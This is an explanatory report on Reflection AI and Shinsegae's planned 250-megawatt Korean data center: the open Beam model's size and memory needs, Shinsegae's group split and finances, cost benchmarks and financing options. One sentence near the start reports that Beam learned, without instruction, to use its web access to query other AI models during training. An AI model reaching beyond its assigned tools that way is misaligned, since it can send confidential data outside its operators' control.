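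Much of the adapting could take place in Korea. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, reports that Reflection released the weights with training recipes (code templates for training the model further on new material) and tools to check how such changes affect its abilities and safety limits. For example, an insurer could train a copy on its past claims, then check whether the copy still refuses harmful requests. The release also includes ready-made settings for popular software that runs models, and a small "drafter" model that speeds Beam up. The drafter proposes several tokens at a time and Beam checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one.

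In the data center, Beam would probably be used mostly for coding and agent tasks, since Reflection designed it for those. Such agents need limits if a customer's data is to stay in the building. Reflection reported that during training, Beam learned without instruction to use its web access to query other AI models. A ministry running Beam on confidential files would want to block such queries.

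Beam's weights come under Apache 2.0, an open-source license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the legal notices. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which came out a day earlier, has stricter terms, requiring any company with more than $20 million in revenue to reach a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model. The Korean joint venture could rent out Beam without such an agreement, but so could Naver or SK. Any advantage over them would have to come from the venture's prices, its service or models that Reflection does not release.

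### How much of a 250-megawatt site would Beam need?

One copy of Beam would need almost none of it. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, Beam's 501 billion parameters fill 501 gigabytes. At 4 bits, they fill about 250 gigabytes, plus a little extra for the scaling factors such formats need. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, loses some accuracy. Reflection has published compressed versions of Beam along with the standard one.

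An Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack, a cabinet of connected computers, contains 72 GPUs with up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 20,700 gigabytes in all. Beam would take up 2.4 percent of that memory at 8 bits per parameter and 1.2 percent at 4 bits. Two GPUs could hold the 8-bit version. Much larger models also fit in one rack, including the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 Max, which Nvidia describes running on this type of machine.

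| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Share of one rack at 8 bits | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 23 billion | 236 GB | 118 GB | 1.1% | FuriosaAI |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 501 GB | 251 GB | 2.4% | Marshall |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 744 GB | 372 GB | 3.6% | IT之家 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 816 GB | 408 GB | 3.9% | Marshall |
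| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB | 11.6% | NVIDIA |

Naver's plans imply about two kilowatts of site power per GPU. At that rate, two GPUs would draw 4 of the site's 250,000 kilowatts. An operator would give each copy more memory than two GPUs provide, because the model also has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Beam accepts up to a million tokens at once, and a few conversations of that length could take up a lot of memory. Even if a single copy used a whole rack, it would draw less than 0.06 percent of the site's power.

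Filling the site would therefore take enough users to require many copies of the model. One copy can serve many people at the same time, and the operator adds copies when answers become slow. Training would use more power than a single copy, but it would not fill the site either. At Naver's ratio, the 10,500 GPUs in the second stage of Beam's training would draw about 21 megawatts, roughly a twelfth of the planned capacity.

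Beam's modest size also lets large customers run it without the data center. A bank could run the model on one server with eight such GPUs in its own building and pay nothing for the license. To keep thousands of GPUs busy, the joint venture would need enough customers who prefer to rent or who need more computing power than a few machines of their own can provide.

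## Why is a retail group entering the data center business?

Shinsegae Group is looking for growth outside Korean retail because sales at E-mart, its hypermarket company, have stopped rising, according to E-mart's accounts. It also wants to use AI in its own shops, but that doesn't explain why it would build a 250-megawatt data center, since the shops would need only a small part of one. The group knows how to develop land and put up large buildings, but its IT subsidiary is small and works mainly for other Shinsegae companies.

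### A group dividing in two

Shinsegae became independent of Samsung in 1997 under Lee Myung-hee, the youngest daughter of Samsung's founder. In 2011 she split E-mart and the department stores into two companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Executes 2024 Regular Personnel Changes*. Her son, Chung Yong-jin, took charge of E-mart, and her daughter, Chung Yoo-kyung, took charge of the department stores. The son's side also includes Starbucks Korea, in which E-mart is the largest shareholder, and Shinsegae Property, which develops the Starfield shopping malls. Chung Yoo-kyung runs the department store company, Shinsegae Co., while her brother is chairman of Shinsegae Group, which still covers both sides.

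The group announced in October 2024 that the two sides would separate completely. In 2025 Lee sold her 10 percent of E-mart to her son and gave about 10 percent of Shinsegae Co. to her daughter, which left each child with just under 30 percent of the company they run. According to Money Today's *Speed of separation between Jung Yong-jin and Jung Yu-kyung groups* (2026), the two sides' joint ownership of the online shop SSG.com remained an obstacle, because South Korea's Fair Trade Commission recognizes relatives' businesses as separate groups only if their cross-holdings in unlisted companies are below 10 percent.

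They have now split SSG.com's business but not its ownership. In August 2026 they finished buying out SSG.com's outside investors for about 1.27 trillion won. On December 1 the company split in two, with SSG.com keeping the grocery business and a new company, Shinsegae Mall, taking fashion, beauty and home goods. E-mart still owns 65.11 percent of both, and Shinsegae Co. owns the other 34.89 percent. *한 지붕서 두 법인으로…SSG닷컴 쪼갠 신세계의 계산* (구, 2026) reported on the day of the split that the two could swap stakes so that each side owns one company outright, but that they had not announced a method or a date. The two sides also still share a company at Uijeongbu station, north of Seoul.

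The separation matters for the data center because Chung Yong-jin's new ventures fall to the E-mart side, which has larger sales but thinner margins than the department store side. In the first nine months of 2026, E-mart's sales were four times those of Shinsegae Co., but its operating profit was about a third as large, according to *계열분리 앞둔 정용진 회장···AI·호텔·할리우드 담고 '탈유통' 승부* (선, 2026). E-mart therefore earned roughly a twelfth as much on each won of sales. In August, 선 (2026) noted in *지분 정리만 남았다···계열분리 막바지 온 이마트·신세계* that the department store side is also worth more on the stock market.

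BizHanKook reports that E-mart made an operating profit of 322.5 billion won on revenue of 28.97 trillion won in 2025, a margin of 1.1 percent. That profit was worth about $215 million at the mid-2026 exchange rate, while the Wall Street Journal put the cost of the data center at billions of dollars.

### Slow growth at home

E-mart's revenue fell 0.2 percent in 2025, while its operating profit rose almost sevenfold from a very low base. *글로벌 투자 늘리는 신세계그룹···국내유통업 뛰어넘는다* (조, 2026) links the group's new ventures to weak consumer spending in South Korea and a stagnant market for physical shops.

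Online shopping has not filled the gap. SSG.com's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 4.9 percent lower than a year earlier, though its loss narrowed from 42.2 billion won to 26.4 billion. In late October, E-mart announced that it would invest another 287 billion won to strengthen Gmarket, an online marketplace it shares with China's Alibaba (이데일리, *이마트, G마켓 경쟁력 강화 위해 2870억원 출자*, 2026). That is almost 90 percent of E-mart's operating profit for 2025.

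A data center could give a retail group steadier income than its shops, because companies that rent computing power often sign for years, while shoppers can go elsewhere any week. 장 (2026) explains in *"데이터센터가 새 먹거리"…삼성SDS·LG CNS·롯데이노, 수익 모델 진화* that Korean IT companies are moving into the business for this reason. An ordinary IT project earns money mostly while the work is going on, but a finished data center keeps earning it from maintenance contracts, GPU rental and colocation, in which customers install their own machines and pay for space, power and cooling.

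How much Shinsegae could earn depends on what it owns. Samsung SDS expects more than 1 trillion won a year from designing, building and operating data centers for other owners once it has contracts for 500 megawatts. At that rate, 250 megawatts would bring in about 500 billion won a year, or 1.7 percent of E-mart's revenue. Renting out GPUs should bring in much more, but it would require buying them first.

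Most companies already in this market have a related business to fall back on. 이 (2026), in *韓, 외부 자본 손잡고 부담 분산… 수익성 확보는 숙제*, reports that many observers see Korean GPU rental companies as less exposed than American start-ups that do little else, because the Korean companies are adding to existing cloud, platform or IT businesses. Shinsegae has such a business, but it is a very small part of a group that mainly sells groceries, clothes and coffee.

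### From shopping malls to data centers

Shinsegae is responsible for the site and the building. Shinsegae Property has relevant experience from opening large malls, which requires a developer to assemble a site, win over a local government and supervise contractors for several years. The E-mart side of the group also has its own builder, Shinsegae Construction.

Only part of this experience carries over. A mall has to be close to shoppers, but that land may be useless for a data center, which has to be where the grid can supply 250 megawatts. Even a very large mall uses a small fraction of that power. Six months after the signing, the partners had still not chosen a site.

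Kim (2026), in *'E-Mart and Shinsegae Property' to Be Managed Directly*, describes the agreement with Reflection as a Shinsegae Property venture. Published accounts do not identify the company that would own Shinsegae's share of the joint venture. If it is Shinsegae Property, Chung will be directly responsible for the project. On June 8 the group nominated him as co-chief executive of Shinsegae Property and said he would take the same post at E-mart, with a formal appointment at the 2027 shareholders' meeting. He had not sat on E-mart's board for 13 years.

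The immediate cause was a scandal at Starbucks Korea, not the data center. In May, the coffee chain angered the public with marketing related to the May 18 Democratization Movement, the 1980 uprising in Gwangju. Chung apologized twice, then said the board and shareholders would judge him as chief executive.

### AI in E-mart's shops

On April 17, a month after the data center announcement, Shinsegae and Reflection agreed to bring AI into six areas of retail: sourcing (finding products and suppliers), ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management. E-mart leads the work because it has the widest range of goods. It set up a task force, which was to begin discussions when Laskin and his project team visited Korea at the end of April, according to The Asia Business Daily. The visit was also to include workshops on how the data center would make money.

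AI could help supermarkets order stock more accurately. A supermarket has to decide today how many boxes of strawberries to stock tomorrow. If it orders too many, some spoil, and if it orders too few, it loses sales. A program that predicts demand from past sales, the weather and planned discounts can reduce both losses. Because E-mart's margins are thin, even small savings can raise its profit substantially. If AI cut E-mart's costs by 0.5 percent of revenue, the company would save about 145 billion won a year, and its operating profit would rise by 45 percent.

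That is a good reason to use AI, but E-mart could get the same benefit by renting computers. Programs that forecast demand are usually far smaller than a large language model, and even Beam would use very little of a 250-megawatt site. The department store business has developed its own system with Seoul National University, using data from 200 million purchases. Kyung (2026) reports in *Shinsegae Co.,Ltd's 'Hyper-Personalized AI for Customers' Recognized by World's Leading Academic Society* that the company plans to introduce AI sales agents in 2027 and expects them to raise the average purchase by up to 46 percent, which is an optimistic forecast.

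E-mart was already using AI by September 2026, according to 구's comparison of Shinsegae with its rival Lotte. Its self-checkout machines detect items that customers have failed to scan. Staff in product development, logistics and finance use AI agents for routine work, such as looking up company rules and doing repetitive tasks for buyers. A chatbot answers customers of E-mart and of Traders, the group's warehouse stores, and quickly deals with more than half of their complaints. This is the only result given as a number, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many complaints the stores settled quickly before the chatbot, or whether the customers were satisfied.

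The work with Reflection has produced fewer results. 구 wrote in September that the companies were still pursuing the six-area plan. In November a group official told No (2026), in *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant*, "We intend to apply AI to E-mart", and mentioned delivery and analyzing shopping habits. Other retailers have made more progress. Han (2026), in *AI Analyzes 4,000 Brands*, reports gains in productivity and in the share of shoppers who buy something, though these are for the Korean industry as a whole rather than E-mart in particular.

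Shinsegae gave up a partnership with OpenAI to work with Reflection. On April 6 it had signed an MOU with OpenAI to plan a service that would let customers use ChatGPT to search for any E-mart product, pay for it and arrange delivery. Eleven days later Shinsegae suspended the talks. An official said that the two partnerships might overlap and that the group wanted to focus. Shinsegae chose Reflection even though OpenAI already had a widely used product and Reflection would not release its first large model for another six months. The episode also shows that the group can drop an MOU within two weeks of signing it.

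### Chung's other deals

The data center is one of several ventures outside retail that Chung took on in 2026. In July, according to No, Shinsegae Property formed a $500 million joint venture with the American developer OKO Group to develop hotels and residences in Asia and North America under the luxury brands Aman and Janu.

Chung also made a Hollywood entertainment deal that appears to involve Warner Bros. Discovery, a film and television company that No's article lists as a keyword. According to 선, the group wants to link a streaming service to its shopping membership and build businesses around well-known films and shows.

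The group also buys stakes in technology start-ups through Pacific Alliance Ventures, E-mart's American venture capital arm, which Chung oversees. In December the Korean press revealed that the fund had invested in Prometheus, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, started in November 2025 with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj. Prometheus develops AI to design and manufacture complex products such as aircraft parts and chips. The fund invested in June, when Prometheus raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion, according to *Shinsegae backs Bezos' Prometheus amid AI investment spree* (No, 2026). Shinsegae did not disclose how much it invested.

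新浪财经's *韩国新世界集团投资贝索斯旗下AI初创公司Prometheus* (2026), citing South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, reports that Pacific Alliance Ventures had earlier invested in Reflection too. Shinsegae is therefore Reflection's partner and part-owner, and it could profit from a sale of Reflection to Nvidia even if nobody builds the data center. The fund also holds shares in Thinking Machines Lab, whose open models compete with Reflection's.

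These ventures require very different work from the group. Hotels earn money from land and buildings, which Shinsegae Property understands. Shinsegae can hold a stake in a start-up without running the business. With the data center, the group would have to sell computing to banks, ministries and other companies for years. 김 (2026), in *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*, calls the move into AI, content and hotels a 12-trillion-won bet and a test of E-mart's ability to pay.

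### How Lotte's approach differs

Lotte, Shinsegae's main rival in retail, has mostly used AI in its existing businesses. Its chairman, Shin Dong-bin, has called this a matter of survival rather than growth. In June, he and about 50 of the group's chief executives took a two-day course, where he built an AI agent himself.

구 gives several examples. The drinks company Lotte Chilsung uses an agent to look for new foreign buyers, which has cut the research from more than 50 hours to about three. An employee checks the results. Lotte Mart uses AI to judge the sweetness and ripeness of fruit, and the department stores offer live translation. Lotte Chilsung's figure is more informative than E-mart's chatbot figure because it compares the same task before and after the agent was introduced, but it covers only one task at one company.

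Lotte is also in the data center business, and entered it long before Shinsegae's project began. Its IT company, Lotte Innovate, has built and run four data centers of its own over about 20 years, and now designs, builds and operates them for others. In September it won a five-year contract to run a center of about 40 megawatts in Ansan from 2027. It is also handling everything from design to maintenance for a 9.9-megawatt center that its client, IGIS Asset Management, aims to finish in December 2028, according to *신성장 동력은 해외 데이터센터…LG CNS·롯데이노베이트의 승부수* (장, 2026).

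Lotte Innovate's orders in this business total about 130 billion won, and the centers it manages have a combined capacity of 110 megawatts, less than half of what Shinsegae plans for one site. When an outside investor pays for the building, the operator needs less money at the start but gives up most of the profit if the center does well. Shinsegae has less experience than Lotte but plans to take a larger risk.

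### Can Shinsegae run a cloud business?

Shinsegae Group has sold little computing to outsiders, which is the obvious objection to its plan. Most of its experience is at Shinsegae I&C, its IT subsidiary. In its first sustainability report, Shinsegae I&C (2023) listed a data center among its sites. In February 2026 it launched Sparos One, a subscription to a private cloud, which is computing reserved for a single customer. BizHanKook argued in March that this background made the new data center an extension of what the group already did.

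That is fair for the type of work, but not for its scale. Shinsegae I&C had sales of 687.2 billion won in 2025, and 66.9 percent of its business in the first half of 2026 came from inside the group, according to *신세계I&C 체질 바꾼 양윤지, 그룹서 실력 인정받았다…AI 사업 탄력* (장, 2026). It spent 1.62 billion won on research and development in those six months, less than half a percent of its sales. Early in the year it also sold its electric car charging assets, which freed it from owning and running the equipment. The data center would involve far more equipment than a network of chargers.

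The company is looking for more outside customers. In July it signed an MOU with the telecoms company KT, under which it would provide cloud technology and KT would bring its business clients and network. In October the group promoted the head of its cloud business to executive rank. Shinsegae also presents its investments in start-ups as a way to learn. An official told No that they were meant "to build our AI capabilities for the medium to long term", but owning a few shares in an AI developer does little to prepare a company to run a data center.

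Shinsegae's better answer is that Reflection would run the machines, as Oladimeji reports. But Reflection rents the computers it uses for training, so it has yet to show that it can run a site of this size either. The joint venture could hire a more experienced company, such as Samsung SDS, which is the preferred bidder to design, build and operate a data center of more than 200 megawatts for Pacific Asset Management, a Korean investment firm.

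## What would 250 megawatts cost, and who would pay?

Neither Reflection nor Shinsegae has published a price for the data center. Comparable Korean projects suggest that 250 megawatts would cost roughly 12 to 15 trillion won ($9 billion to $11 billion) with chips, and 3 to 4 trillion won without them. E-mart could not pay for either version out of its earnings. In 2025 it earned 1.81 trillion won before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA, a rough measure of the cash a business generates), and it has since committed more than that to two other purchases. The partners have not publicly named an outside investor or lender.

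### How many GPUs would fit?

Chips make up most of the price, so the estimate starts with how many the site could run. Engineers account for cooling and electrical losses with an overhead factor, the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a factor of 1.25, which is reasonable for a new building, 250 megawatts leave 200 for computing. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 racks draws roughly 140 kilowatts at full load. The calculation is then:

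GPUs = 72 × site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per rack)

That gives about 1,430 racks and 103,000 GPUs. The overhead and the rack power are assumptions, because the partners haven't announced a cooling design or a chip generation. The table varies both, and its last column uses 200 kilowatts per rack to represent newer machines, which draw more power per rack.

| What the 250 MW covers | Power for computers | GPUs at 140 kW per rack | GPUs at 200 kW per rack |
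|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only | 250 MW | 129,000 | 90,000 |
| Whole site, overhead factor of 1.25 | 200 MW | 103,000 | 72,000 |
| Whole site, same ratio as Yongin (1.56) | 160 MW | 82,000 | 58,000 |

The figure in the Yongin row is probably too low, since a grid connection usually includes some spare capacity. Fewer GPUs don't necessarily mean less computing power, because newer chips each do more work.

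The earlier estimate of 125,000 GPUs used Naver's ratio of two kilowatts per GPU, but a GB300 rack alone uses 1.94 kilowatts per GPU. That would leave almost nothing for cooling, so Naver's 200 megawatts may include only the computers' power use. If Shinsegae's 250 megawatts must power the whole site, 103,000 GPUs is the better estimate.

### What would the site cost?

One estimate of the cost per gigawatt comes from the South Korean government's national plan for AI data centers. 이데일리's *AI 심장에 1000조 쏟는다"…전국 18.4GW AIDC 구축 승부수* (2026) puts the plan at 1,000 trillion won for 18.4 gigawatts, and 장's *정부 AI 데이터센터 1000조 투자 계획...산업계 환영 속 환경 관리 과제 부상* (2026) also describes the 1,000 trillion won as investment in AI data centers. That is about 54 trillion won per gigawatt, or 13.6 trillion won for 250 megawatts.

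GS's budget for Donghae, 30 trillion won for buildings and facilities and up to 120 trillion with chips, gives a similar result. If those sums cover the full 2.4 gigawatts, a site of Shinsegae's size would cost 3.1 trillion won without chips and up to 12.5 trillion with them. If they cover only the first 1.2 gigawatts, both results double, and the total with chips would be far above the government's figure. The comparison also suggests that the government's 1,000 trillion won includes chips, since it is more than four times GS's price for buildings and facilities of the same capacity.

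Naver's contract with Brookfield, for up to $9 billion, provides a third benchmark. If the money is for the 200 megawatts Naver plans next, the price is $45 billion per gigawatt, and 250 megawatts would cost $11.25 billion. That is 15.3 trillion won at about 1,360 won to the dollar, the rate E-mart used in an October filing.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Won per gigawatt | Won for 250 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
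| GS, buildings and facilities | 30 trillion won for 2.4 GW | 12.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| GS, with chips | Up to 120 trillion won for 2.4 GW | 50 trillion | 12.5 trillion |
| Government plan | 1,000 trillion won for 18.4 GW | 54 trillion | 13.6 trillion |
| Naver and Brookfield | Up to $9 billion for 200 MW | 61 trillion | 15.3 trillion |

All three benchmarks are plans. Nobody has finished an AI data center of this size in South Korea, so there are no final costs to check them against. The GS and Naver figures are also upper limits.

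The Korean press has generally used a lower number. In July, 진 (2026) reported talk of a total investment of "10 trillion won or more" in *롯데는 '본업' 신세계는 '신사업'⋯유통공룡 생존법 갈렸다*, but did not say who made the estimate or whether it included chips. Ten trillion won is about $7.4 billion, which fits the "billions of dollars" that the Wall Street Journal reported in March. That is far too much for a building alone, so the estimate presumably includes at least most of the chips.

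At GS's proportions, about a quarter of the money would go to the building and its equipment and about three quarters to the chips. On the government's benchmark, that means 3.4 trillion won for the building and equipment and 10.2 trillion won for the chips. The split matters to lenders because a building can earn rent for decades, while GPUs lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out.

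If the owner wrote off 10.2 trillion won of chips over five years and 3.4 trillion won of building over 20, the annual cost would be 2.2 trillion won. Borrowing the full amount at 5.8 percent, the rate Shinsegae's property company recently paid on one kind of bond, would add almost 0.8 trillion won of interest in the first year. The site would have to earn roughly 3 trillion won that year, a tenth of E-mart's annual revenue, to cover these costs before the owner paid for any electricity or staff.

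The same 3 trillion won, divided among 103,000 GPUs, comes to about 3,300 won ($2.45) per GPU for every hour of the year. If customers rent the GPUs for only 60 percent of those hours, the owner has to charge about 5,500 won ($4.10) per hour to cover its costs. An owner who takes a long time to find customers therefore loses money quickly, especially in the early years, when the chips are worth most.

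The partners' plan to build in phases would reduce this risk. A first phase of 40 megawatts, like the one at Solaseado, would cost about 2.2 trillion won at the government's price per gigawatt. The partners would still have to secure land and a grid connection for the full project.

### Two November figures that are easy to misread

Two large sums appeared in Korean articles about Shinsegae's new businesses in November 2026, and neither is a price for the data center.

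The smaller figure is 1.4 trillion won. On November 17, 선 reported that Shinsegae was trying to raise 1 trillion won of a 1.4-trillion-won investment from outside the group, and warned about the burden of repayment. Shinsegae had announced a Hollywood investment of the same size six weeks earlier. According to 구 (2026), in *신세계, 워너브라더스 인수에 1.4조 투자*, Shinsegae Property is putting $1 billion, or about 1.4 trillion won, into Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. The group hopes to use the two studios' films and characters in its malls and in a planned theme park in Hwaseong, south of Seoul.

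The larger figure comes from 김's November 23 Newspim headline, which describes a "12-trillion-won bet" on AI, content and hotels. The most likely breakdown is 10 trillion won for the data center, 1.4 trillion for Warner Bros. and 0.75 trillion for the hotel venture with OKO Group, a total of 12.15 trillion. If so, the headline repeats the July press estimate for the data center and adds no new evidence of its cost.

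### What can E-mart afford?

In the first nine months of 2026, E-mart's operating profit fell 45.4 percent to 181.3 billion won, on sales of 21.5 trillion won. It made a net loss of 56.8 billion won, compared with a net profit of 362.6 billion won a year earlier. The third quarter was especially weak, with an operating profit of 46.1 billion won and a net profit of 0.6 billion won, according to IANS's *Starbucks Coffee Korea operator Emart's Q3 net plunges 99.8 pc* (2026).

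Much of the damage came from Starbucks Korea, which lost 45.3 billion won in the quarter. Customers were still angry about its May promotion, and the chain skipped its usual summer one. 이데일리's *이마트, 3분기 영업익 461억원…"본업 호조에도 스벅 적자 부담"* (2026) also calls Starbucks the main drag on the group's results.

E-mart's stand-alone accounts, which exclude subsidiaries such as Starbucks Korea, show a third-quarter operating profit of 166 billion won on sales of 5.1 trillion. 선 (2026) reported in *이마트, 3분기 별도 영업익 1660억 전년 동기比 46%↑* that this profit was 46 percent higher than a year earlier. The Traders warehouse stores had a record quarter. A lender could reasonably treat the Starbucks loss as temporary, but four quarters like this one would produce 664 billion won in operating profit, about a twentieth of the data center's likely cost.

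E-mart has also spent 2.19 trillion won on two other deals in about two months, more than its EBITDA for 2025. Its share of the SSG.com buyout in August cost 827.5 billion won, and the Warner Bros. investment cost 1.36 trillion at the exchange rate in its filing. The total excludes the 287 billion won for Gmarket, which came later in October.

NICE Investors Service, a Korean credit rating agency, calculated how the two purchases would affect E-mart's debt if it borrowed all the money. *이마트, 美콘텐츠 베팅에 1.36조…SSG까지 두달 새 2.2조 썼다* (김, 2026) reports the results, which cover E-mart and its subsidiaries.

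| Measure | End of June 2026 | After both purchases, if fully borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total borrowings | 12.76 trillion won | 14.95 trillion won |
| Borrowings minus cash | 9.87 trillion won | 12.06 trillion won |
| Liabilities as a share of equity | 133.7% | 155.7% |
| Borrowings as a share of assets | 34.6% | 39.0% |

NICE rates E-mart AA- with a stable outlook, a strong grade that lets the company borrow fairly cheaply. NICE would consider a downgrade if E-mart's borrowings stayed above 50 percent of its assets. Song Young-jin, the analyst who wrote the report, said E-mart had invested more in a short time than its cash generation could support, and that the Hollywood venture would take a while to produce profits.

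NICE's calculation leaves out the data center, but its numbers can be used to estimate roughly how the project would affect E-mart's debt ratio. If borrowings of 14.95 trillion won are 39 percent of assets, E-mart has assets of about 38.3 trillion won. It could borrow roughly 8.4 trillion won more, and spend it all on assets, before reaching the 50 percent line. Paying for a 13.6-trillion-won data center entirely with debt on E-mart's own accounts would raise the ratio to about 55 percent. Borrowing 3.4 trillion won for the building alone would raise it to 44 percent.

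E-mart might therefore be able to borrow for the building and keep its rating, but this ratio is a lenient test because a new data center counts as an asset worth its full price from the first day, even if nobody rents it. E-mart already looks weaker when its debt is compared with its earnings. After the two purchases, its borrowings minus cash would be about 6.7 times its 2025 EBITDA, up from 5.4 times, and its operating profit has fallen since 2025.

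### Shinsegae Property's competing plans

Shinsegae Property, which appears to be leading the data center project, has less debt than E-mart's other businesses. But it already plans to invest 13 trillion won in malls and other large developments by 2030, according to *신세계그룹 정용진 책임경영 첫 번째 대형 시험대 섰다* (안, 2026). These include the Hwaseong theme park, Starfield malls in Cheongna and Gwangju, and the redevelopment of a bus terminal in eastern Seoul. Adding the data center would roughly double the planned investment.

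The company's operating profit more than tripled in 2025 to 467.4 billion won, but that included one-off gains, such as the sale of part of the Cheongna project. Borrowings fell 16.8 percent to 1.4 trillion won. Even before the largest projects began, the company spent 306.3 billion won on investments, more than the 181.7 billion won of cash its operations brought in.

Shinsegae Property has covered such gaps by bringing in partners. An IGIS Asset Management fund owns 49 percent of the Starfield mall in Goyang, and Hana Financial Group and the American firm Bain Capital are among the investors in Cheongna. The company also sells hybrid bonds, which pay interest like debt but have such long terms that accountants can count them as equity. It recently replaced an issue of these bonds with one that raised 100 billion won more and lowered the interest rate from 6.85 to 5.80 percent.

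This experience is the best reason to think the group could finance a data center. Investors have trusted it with large projects, and it knows how to share ownership with them. But those projects were malls, which Shinsegae has run for years and which keep much of their value if one tenant leaves. A fund that bought 49 percent of an AI data center would be relying on a company with almost no record of selling computing to outsiders.

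### Four ways to pay for a data center

The partners have four main ways to fund the project, which they can combine. They can put in their own money, borrow against the project, have another company buy the chips, or get customers to commit in advance.

**Equity** is money that the owners put in and can lose. Lenders usually want owners to provide a meaningful part of the cost, so that the owners take the first losses if the project fails. If the owners of a 13.6-trillion-won data center put in 30 percent, they would need about 4.1 trillion won. If Shinsegae and Reflection split that equally, each would put in about 2 trillion won, or $1.5 billion. For Shinsegae, that would be nearly as much as the SSG.com and Warner Bros. purchases combined. For Reflection, it would be about a third of all the money it has raised, and its commitments to rent computers in the United States already exceed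 everything it has raised.

**Project debt** is a loan that the lender expects to recover from the data center's own income. After a default, the lender can often seize the building and equipment but cannot demand the money from the owners. That would protect E-mart unless the banks insisted on a guarantee from it. With no claim on the owners, a careful bank will want to see a site, permits, a grid connection and paying customers before it lends. If E-mart shared control of the joint venture with Reflection, it would normally not have to add the venture's debt to its own accounts, and NICE's debt ratio would rise much less.

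**A separate company that owns the chips** can remove the largest cost from the joint venture. Investors fund the company, which buys the GPUs and rents them out. The user pays rent over several years instead of the full price at the start, but normally pays more in total because the rent has to cover the investors' profit and the risk that the chips lose value.

**Advance commitments from customers** make the other three easier to get. If a bank promises to rent 5,000 GPUs for five years, the data center has a predictable income, and a lender can calculate how much debt that income will support. A customer may also pay some of the rent early. Lenders judge a promise by the customer's finances, so they value one from a large bank or a ministry more than one from a start-up. Reflection could itself rent part of the site, but a careful lender would probably give little weight to its promise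 until the company has much more revenue.

### How Naver did it

Naver's contract with Brookfield combines several of these methods. Brookfield will set up a special-purpose company to acquire the GPUs, data centers and other AI infrastructure, 변 reported. Such a company exists for a single project, which keeps the project's assets and debts separate from those of its investors.

The infrastructure contract also met the last of several conditions for a $1 billion equity investment that Nvidia had agreed to make, which released the money. Nvidia's willingness to invest gave the project credibility, while the condition protected Nvidia from putting in money before somebody had agreed to pay for the equipment. Nvidia should also get part of its $1 billion back in sales if the new company buys Nvidia's GPUs, as Naver's plans suggest it will.

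Naver doesn't have to raise $9 billion at the start, and Brookfield gets an established internet company as its partner. Naver already runs large data centers and needs computing power for its own search, shopping and cloud services, so it can use some of the GPUs itself if outside customers are slow to arrive.

Shinsegae could offer an investor much less, because its shops need little computing and the project would depend on outside customers from the beginning. An investor might therefore ask for a higher return, a guarantee from E-mart or signed contracts with tenants. Nvidia is a more promising backer, since it owns part of Reflection and wants to sell the chips. Its investment in Naver's project also shows that it is willing to invest in a Korean AI data center once others have committed.

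Other investors are looking for projects like this. *삼성전자 등 삼성 6개사, 美 AI 인프라기업 '헬릭스'에 10억불 투자* (김, 2026) reports that six Samsung companies agreed in September to invest a total of $1 billion in Helix Digital Infrastructure, an AI infrastructure company founded by the American investment firm KKR. Such companies pool money from many investors and can spread it over several sites. Shinsegae has to persuade one of these companies that its project is better than those of SK, GS or Naver, which all have more experience with either energy or computing.

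### The fall in AI shares

Raising the money has probably become harder since the summer. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, closed at 4,968 on November 17, according to Newsway. It had passed 9,000 five months earlier, so it had lost around 45 percent. The index covers the whole market, but the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make up a large share of it, and both depend on demand for AI.

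Lower share prices make equity more expensive, because a company whose share price has halved must sell twice as many new shares to raise the same amount. Reflection isn't listed, but investors compare private AI companies with listed ones, so it may have to accept a valuation below the $25 billion it had in March. E-mart could also sell shares, but Chung would have to buy some himself or let his stake of just under 30 percent shrink.

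A fall in chip shares affects loans less directly. E-mart's ability to repay its bonds depends mainly on its supermarkets, and lower chip shares don't make those less profitable. A lender to the data center would worry more, because investors who doubt AI spending also have reason to doubt future GPU rents. A lender that expects lower rents will lend less against each chip. Weaker demand could also make the chips cheaper, which would help a project that hasn't bought any yet.

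Naver and GS have continued with their plans through the downturn, but both had agreed on much of those plans before the market fell. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of the terms a new project would get. Shinsegae and Reflection still have to negotiate their terms, and Shinsegae was already seeking 1 trillion won for Warner Bros. in the same market.

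## Why did the US government call the deal a win?

The Trump administration welcomed the deal because it wants allies to build their AI systems on American chips and models instead of Chinese ones. Shinsegae called the project the first leading case under the American AI Exports Program, but US officials had only endorsed it. The program had no procedure for selecting a single deal until November 30, 2026, more than eight months after the signing.

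### What officials said

The Commerce and State departments praised the deal in different terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the signing to show Washington's support, according to The Korea Times, and promised unspecified help. Two weeks later, when the export program opened for applications, he said it would ensure "that the future of AI is led by the United States". His statement, in the Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), was about the whole program and didn't mention Shinsegae.

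In a post on X that The Star quotes, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, wrote that the countries building AI infrastructure now will shape how the world governs AI. "America's job is to make sure our allies are building it with us," he added. The word "win" is the news agency AFP's summary of the administration's reaction. AFP also added the reference to a race with China, which does not appear in the words it quotes from Helberg.

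Other officials do talk about a race. David Fogel of the Commerce Department said in July, "This is a race America has to win," according to the IANS news agency's report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal story, *US startup Reflection AI is working with South Korea's Shinsegae Group*, described AI chips and models as a diplomatic tool for the administration.

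### How the export program works

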